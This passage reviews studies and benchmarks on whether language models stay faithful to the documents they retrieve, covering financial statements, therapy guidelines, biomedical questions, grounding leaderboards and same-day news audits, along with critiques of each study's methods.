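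Kamble, Russak and colleagues (2025) built FailSafeQA, a financial test that simulates uploads of degraded, irrelevant and empty documents. They score robustness to these problems separately from grounding in the context, which makes sense because a model that always answers could look robust while inventing the contents of its answers.

### The right statement among similar ones

In November 2026, the AI software company Seekr published a study of how models perform when the right document has near-copies. The company asked two older open models 80 questions about US Treasury financial statements (Sugue, 2026, *Study finds AI can use wrong document despite retrieval*). The table gives their accuracy.

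| What the model received | Llama-3.3-70B (%) | Qwen2.5-72B (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Only the right statement | 95.0 | 92.5 |
| The right statement and similar ones from other years | 85.0 | 87.5 |
| Results of a search across all statements | 37.1 | 30.4 |

The last row counts only the questions that the models answered, so it isn't strictly comparable with the others.

The first two rows support a firmer conclusion than most tests on real documents. Both conditions included the right statement, and each model's parametric knowledge was the same in both, so the added statements are the likely cause of the drop. The most likely error is taking a figure from the wrong year. But the drop is eight questions for Llama and four for Qwen. Even if every changed answer was a loss, chance would produce such a one-sided result 12.5% of the time for Qwen and less than 1% of the time for Llama.

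The search hurt the results far more than the similar statements did. Sugue reports that most of the gap in the last row came from the search selecting the wrong record, which a model can't fix by reading more faithfully.

Native retrieval might help when the right statement is present, because a trace that quotes the year beside the figure would make a mix-up between years visible. However, CARE's reward would not require the trace to quote the year, since a figure from the wrong year also occurs in the context.

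Seekr has a commercial interest in these findings. It used attribution, a technique that estimates how much each source influenced an answer, to identify the use of wrong documents, and it sells software that ranks the sources behind each sentence. Seekr recommends the ranking for checking whether a response is based on retrieved sources or on the model's prior knowledge. The accuracy figures don't depend on attribution, but the company's account of which document a model relied on does.

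Current models still make mistakes with Treasury records when the task is harder. In *TreasuryQA Bench* (2026), an agent has to search a file store for the right scanned record and report one figure from it, using a service that converts scans into text. In October 2026, Claude Opus 5.5 succeeded in 64.8% of its attempts and Gemini 4 Argon in 60.0%. Gemini was usually right when it answered but often ran out of time, while Claude answered quickly and made more reading errors.

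Most of the failures were wrong numbers, and many were off by a single digit, which looks more like misreading than recall from training. The conversion service could also have introduced some of the errors before the model read the document. If it turned a 3 into an 8, an agent that reported the 8 would be faithful to its context but wrong about the record. The agents also tended to report the printed figure even when their own check contradicted it, which is roughly the opposite of parametric override.

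A script graded every reply, so these scores avoid the biases of model judges. But the benchmark has commercial backing. Staff at Veris AI, which built the simulated file store, created the benchmark and released it with Reducto, which supplied the conversion service.

### Finding a fact without using it

A model can also find the right fact and not use it in a decision. Liu (2026), in *Reading Is Not Using*, tested this with investment judgments. Liu kept the company information fixed, including a risk disclosure, and added unrelated text until the input grew from 2,000 to 128,000 tokens.

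When asked directly, the models retrieved the disclosure accurately from the long inputs. But its influence on their investment judgments fell until it was no larger than random variation. The pattern held across model families and types of judgment, and when Liu removed real disclosures from 10-K filings, the annual reports that US companies submit to regulators. More capable models kept using the disclosure in longer inputs, but it eventually stopped influencing them too.

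Removing the disclosure tests whether it affected the judgment, which a quotation alone can't show. The same disclosure did matter when the surrounding text was short, so a sensible investor's decision that the risk is too small to matter would not explain these results.

How the system passed information to the model made a large difference. When it cut the text into chunks and summarized each one, the summaries omitted the relevant information. Placing a short, structured restatement of the disclosure next to the decision restored the disclosure's influence. Native retrieval also restates evidence close to the conclusion, but the model first has to recognize that the disclosure matters, which in a long filing may be harder than restating it.

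### Therapy guidelines

Medical protocols are a demanding test of faithfulness because they can differ from what a model would predict. *CARE-RAG* (Potluri, Rasgon and colleagues, 2025), which is unrelated to the CARE training method, tested models on the guidelines for Written Exposure Therapy, a brief treatment for post-traumatic stress disorder.

The study used 18 multiple-choice questions, 10 yes/no questions and 5 open ones. Each question came with three contexts: one with relevant passages, one that mixed these with distractors, and one with only plausible passages that didn't support the answer. The paper doesn't report separate scores for the three contexts, which would show how much the models depended on the right text. It also refers to 20 models but lists results for 18.

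Thirteen of the 18 models answered every multiple-choice question correctly. The yes/no scores can't support a ranking because the models weren't all graded on the same number of questions. Qwen2.5-3B scored 0.875, or seven out of eight, which is impossible with 10 or 30 questions, and GPT-4o-mini scored 0.9, which is impossible with eight.

Potluri and colleagues also had a language model rate how well the retrieved text supported each model's reasoning, on a scale from 0 to 1. The ratings ranged from 0.745 for Qwen2.5-3B to 0.903 for Gemini 2.5 Flash. The models that the paper classes as reasoning models averaged 0.83, and the others averaged 0.84. This comparison is weak evidence about reasoning, because the paper's classification is doubtful in counting Claude 3.5 Haiku as a reasoning model but not Gemini 2.5 Pro.

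Such a rating can be misleading by itself. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B received 0.882 for the support behind its reasoning, but it got only 22% of the multiple-choice questions right and none of the yes/no questions. Guessing would normally do better on yes/no questions, so the model may have failed to give its answers in the required format, which would not be a failure of reading or memory.

### Biomedical questions with a written rationale

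*Reason and Verify* (Khan, Rodriguez and Queudot, 2026) extends an ordinary search system with a step that resembles native retrieval. The system first rewrites the question as a better search query, and a second model reorders the results by relevance. The answering model then writes a rationale that ties each smaller claim to a specific stretch of the retrieved text. A final check sorts the claims into eight categories that distinguish, for example, evidence that states a claim from evidence that only implies it.

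With Llama-3-8B, the system correctly answered 89.1% of the yes/no questions in BioASQ and 73.0% of those in PubMedQA, both biomedical datasets. Writing a rationale improved accuracy over plain retrieval, and choosing worked examples to suit each question and reordering the search results improved it further. Khan and colleagues also had human experts assess the rationales, but only in a pilot study.

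A good score on PubMedQA is weak evidence that a model used its documents. *PubMed Reasoner* (2026) describes a GPT-based system that refines its searches and scores 78.32%, slightly above the reported human expert performance. The GPT model scored only about 3 points lower without retrieval. Plain retrieval did worse than no retrieval, probably because a single rough search brought in irrelevant text. If a model gets about three-quarters of the questions right without documents, many of its right answers with them could also come from memory or guesswork.

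The eight-category check is therefore more relevant to context-faithfulness than the accuracy scores, because it can identify claims that the retrieved text doesn't support even when the final answer is right. However, it can't show whether the model wrote the rationale to fit an answer it had already chosen.

### Rankings of grounded answers and summaries

Some public leaderboards directly score how well a model's output agrees with a supplied document. Vectara, a company that sells retrieval software, asks models to summarize documents and uses its own model to judge whether each summary is consistent with its source. Google DeepMind's FACTS Grounding requires longer responses based on a document, and uses language models to judge whether each response addresses the request and whether the document supports its claims. Both checks are necessary because a response can be fully supported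 by the document but too vague to be useful.

These scores measure context-faithfulness, so a summary of the short Curie passage would lose credit for adding either that she won two Nobel Prizes, which is true, or that she won three, which is false. The judge can catch both additions without determining whether the model remembered them or made them up.

A ranking is also a poor way to tell whether reasoning helps. Reasoning models usually differ from other models in age, size and training, so a gap between them could have many causes. Comparisons of the same model with reasoning on and off are more informative, and those described earlier had mixed results.

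Seekr accepts that the best models are very good at summarizing a document they are given, and calls this "mostly solved". It objects that business systems first have to find the document, often in collections that nobody has checked, and then pass the result through several more steps. Seekr sells tools for such systems, so it has an interest in making this argument, but the Treasury results give it some support. The same two models did well when given only the right statement and badly when a search had to find it.

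Developers' system cards often report factual correctness rather than faithfulness to a given context. OpenAI ran its models with web browsing on prompts representative of ChatGPT use, and used a grading model with web access to look for factual errors. The share of claims with errors was 65% lower for GPT-5 with reasoning than for o3, and 26% lower for GPT-5 without reasoning than for GPT-4o. People agreed with the grader on 75% of the claims they checked, and OpenAI concluded from the disagreements that the grader tended to catch more errors than people did.

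Under this method, repeating a false date from a web page counts as an error, while ignoring the page and recalling the true date counts as correct. The results therefore don't show how closely the models kept to the pages they read.

Error rates also depend on how often a model declines to answer. In a test of short factual questions without web access, the small reasoning version of GPT-5 answered 22% correctly and o4-mini answered 24% correctly. But the GPT-5 model got 26% wrong, compared with 75% for o4-mini, because it declined to answer about half the questions.

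### Why an error seldom reveals its cause

Tests of whole systems can show how often a system fails on a particular kind of document, and sometimes which step failed. Questions about the day's news limit how much a model can rely on memory, because it can't have learned the answers in training.

Stanford HAI's *Reading Today's Headlines Through AI* describes an audit in which six commercial chatbots each answered 2,100 same-day news questions from six regions and languages. *Web Retrieval Flusters LLMs*, which appears to describe the same audit, reports accuracy on multiple-choice questions ranging from 69% for GPT-4o mini to 95.6% for Gemini 3 Flash. Accuracy fell by 11 to 22 points when the models had to answer without a list of options.

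Failed retrieval was the most common cause of error, at 38.8%. The next most common was retrieving a source that was on the right topic but whose details didn't correctly answer the question. The chatbots did worst in Hindi, averaging 79.3%, and often cited English sources for Hindi questions. Memory may still have played some part, because a model that can't remember the result of today's election can still give the name of whoever it remembers holding the office yesterday.

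With older material, even a careful reading of the answers may not settle what went wrong. A psychologist and a psychiatrist who reviewed the therapy answers for Potluri and colleagues noted that many models answered that a therapist could give feedback on the patient's writing in the first session. Therapists typically don't give specific feedback at that point, but they may comment on how long the patient wrote or whether the handwriting is legible.

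The models may have relied on a general belief that feedback is helpful, which would be parametric override. They may also have misread the guidelines or based their answers on the comments that therapists are allowed to make. The reviewers called the issue a gray area and said that a model could fail the question yet still give the right feedback in a real session.

To separate these causes, the researchers could give the models one version of the guidelines that clearly permits feedback and another that forbids it. If the answers matched each version, the original wording would be the more likely cause. Researchers would usually have to write these versions themselves, because real documents rarely come with them.

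Checking the source of an answer gives some of this information without altering the document. The Decoder's *AI models often give the right answers* describes CiteVQA, a test from Peking University and the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory that gives credit only when both the answer and the cited location are correct, so it catches right answers that cite the wrong evidence. But a model that answered from memory and then found the correct citation would still pass, and a wrong answer with a wrong citation could come from either poor reading or memory.
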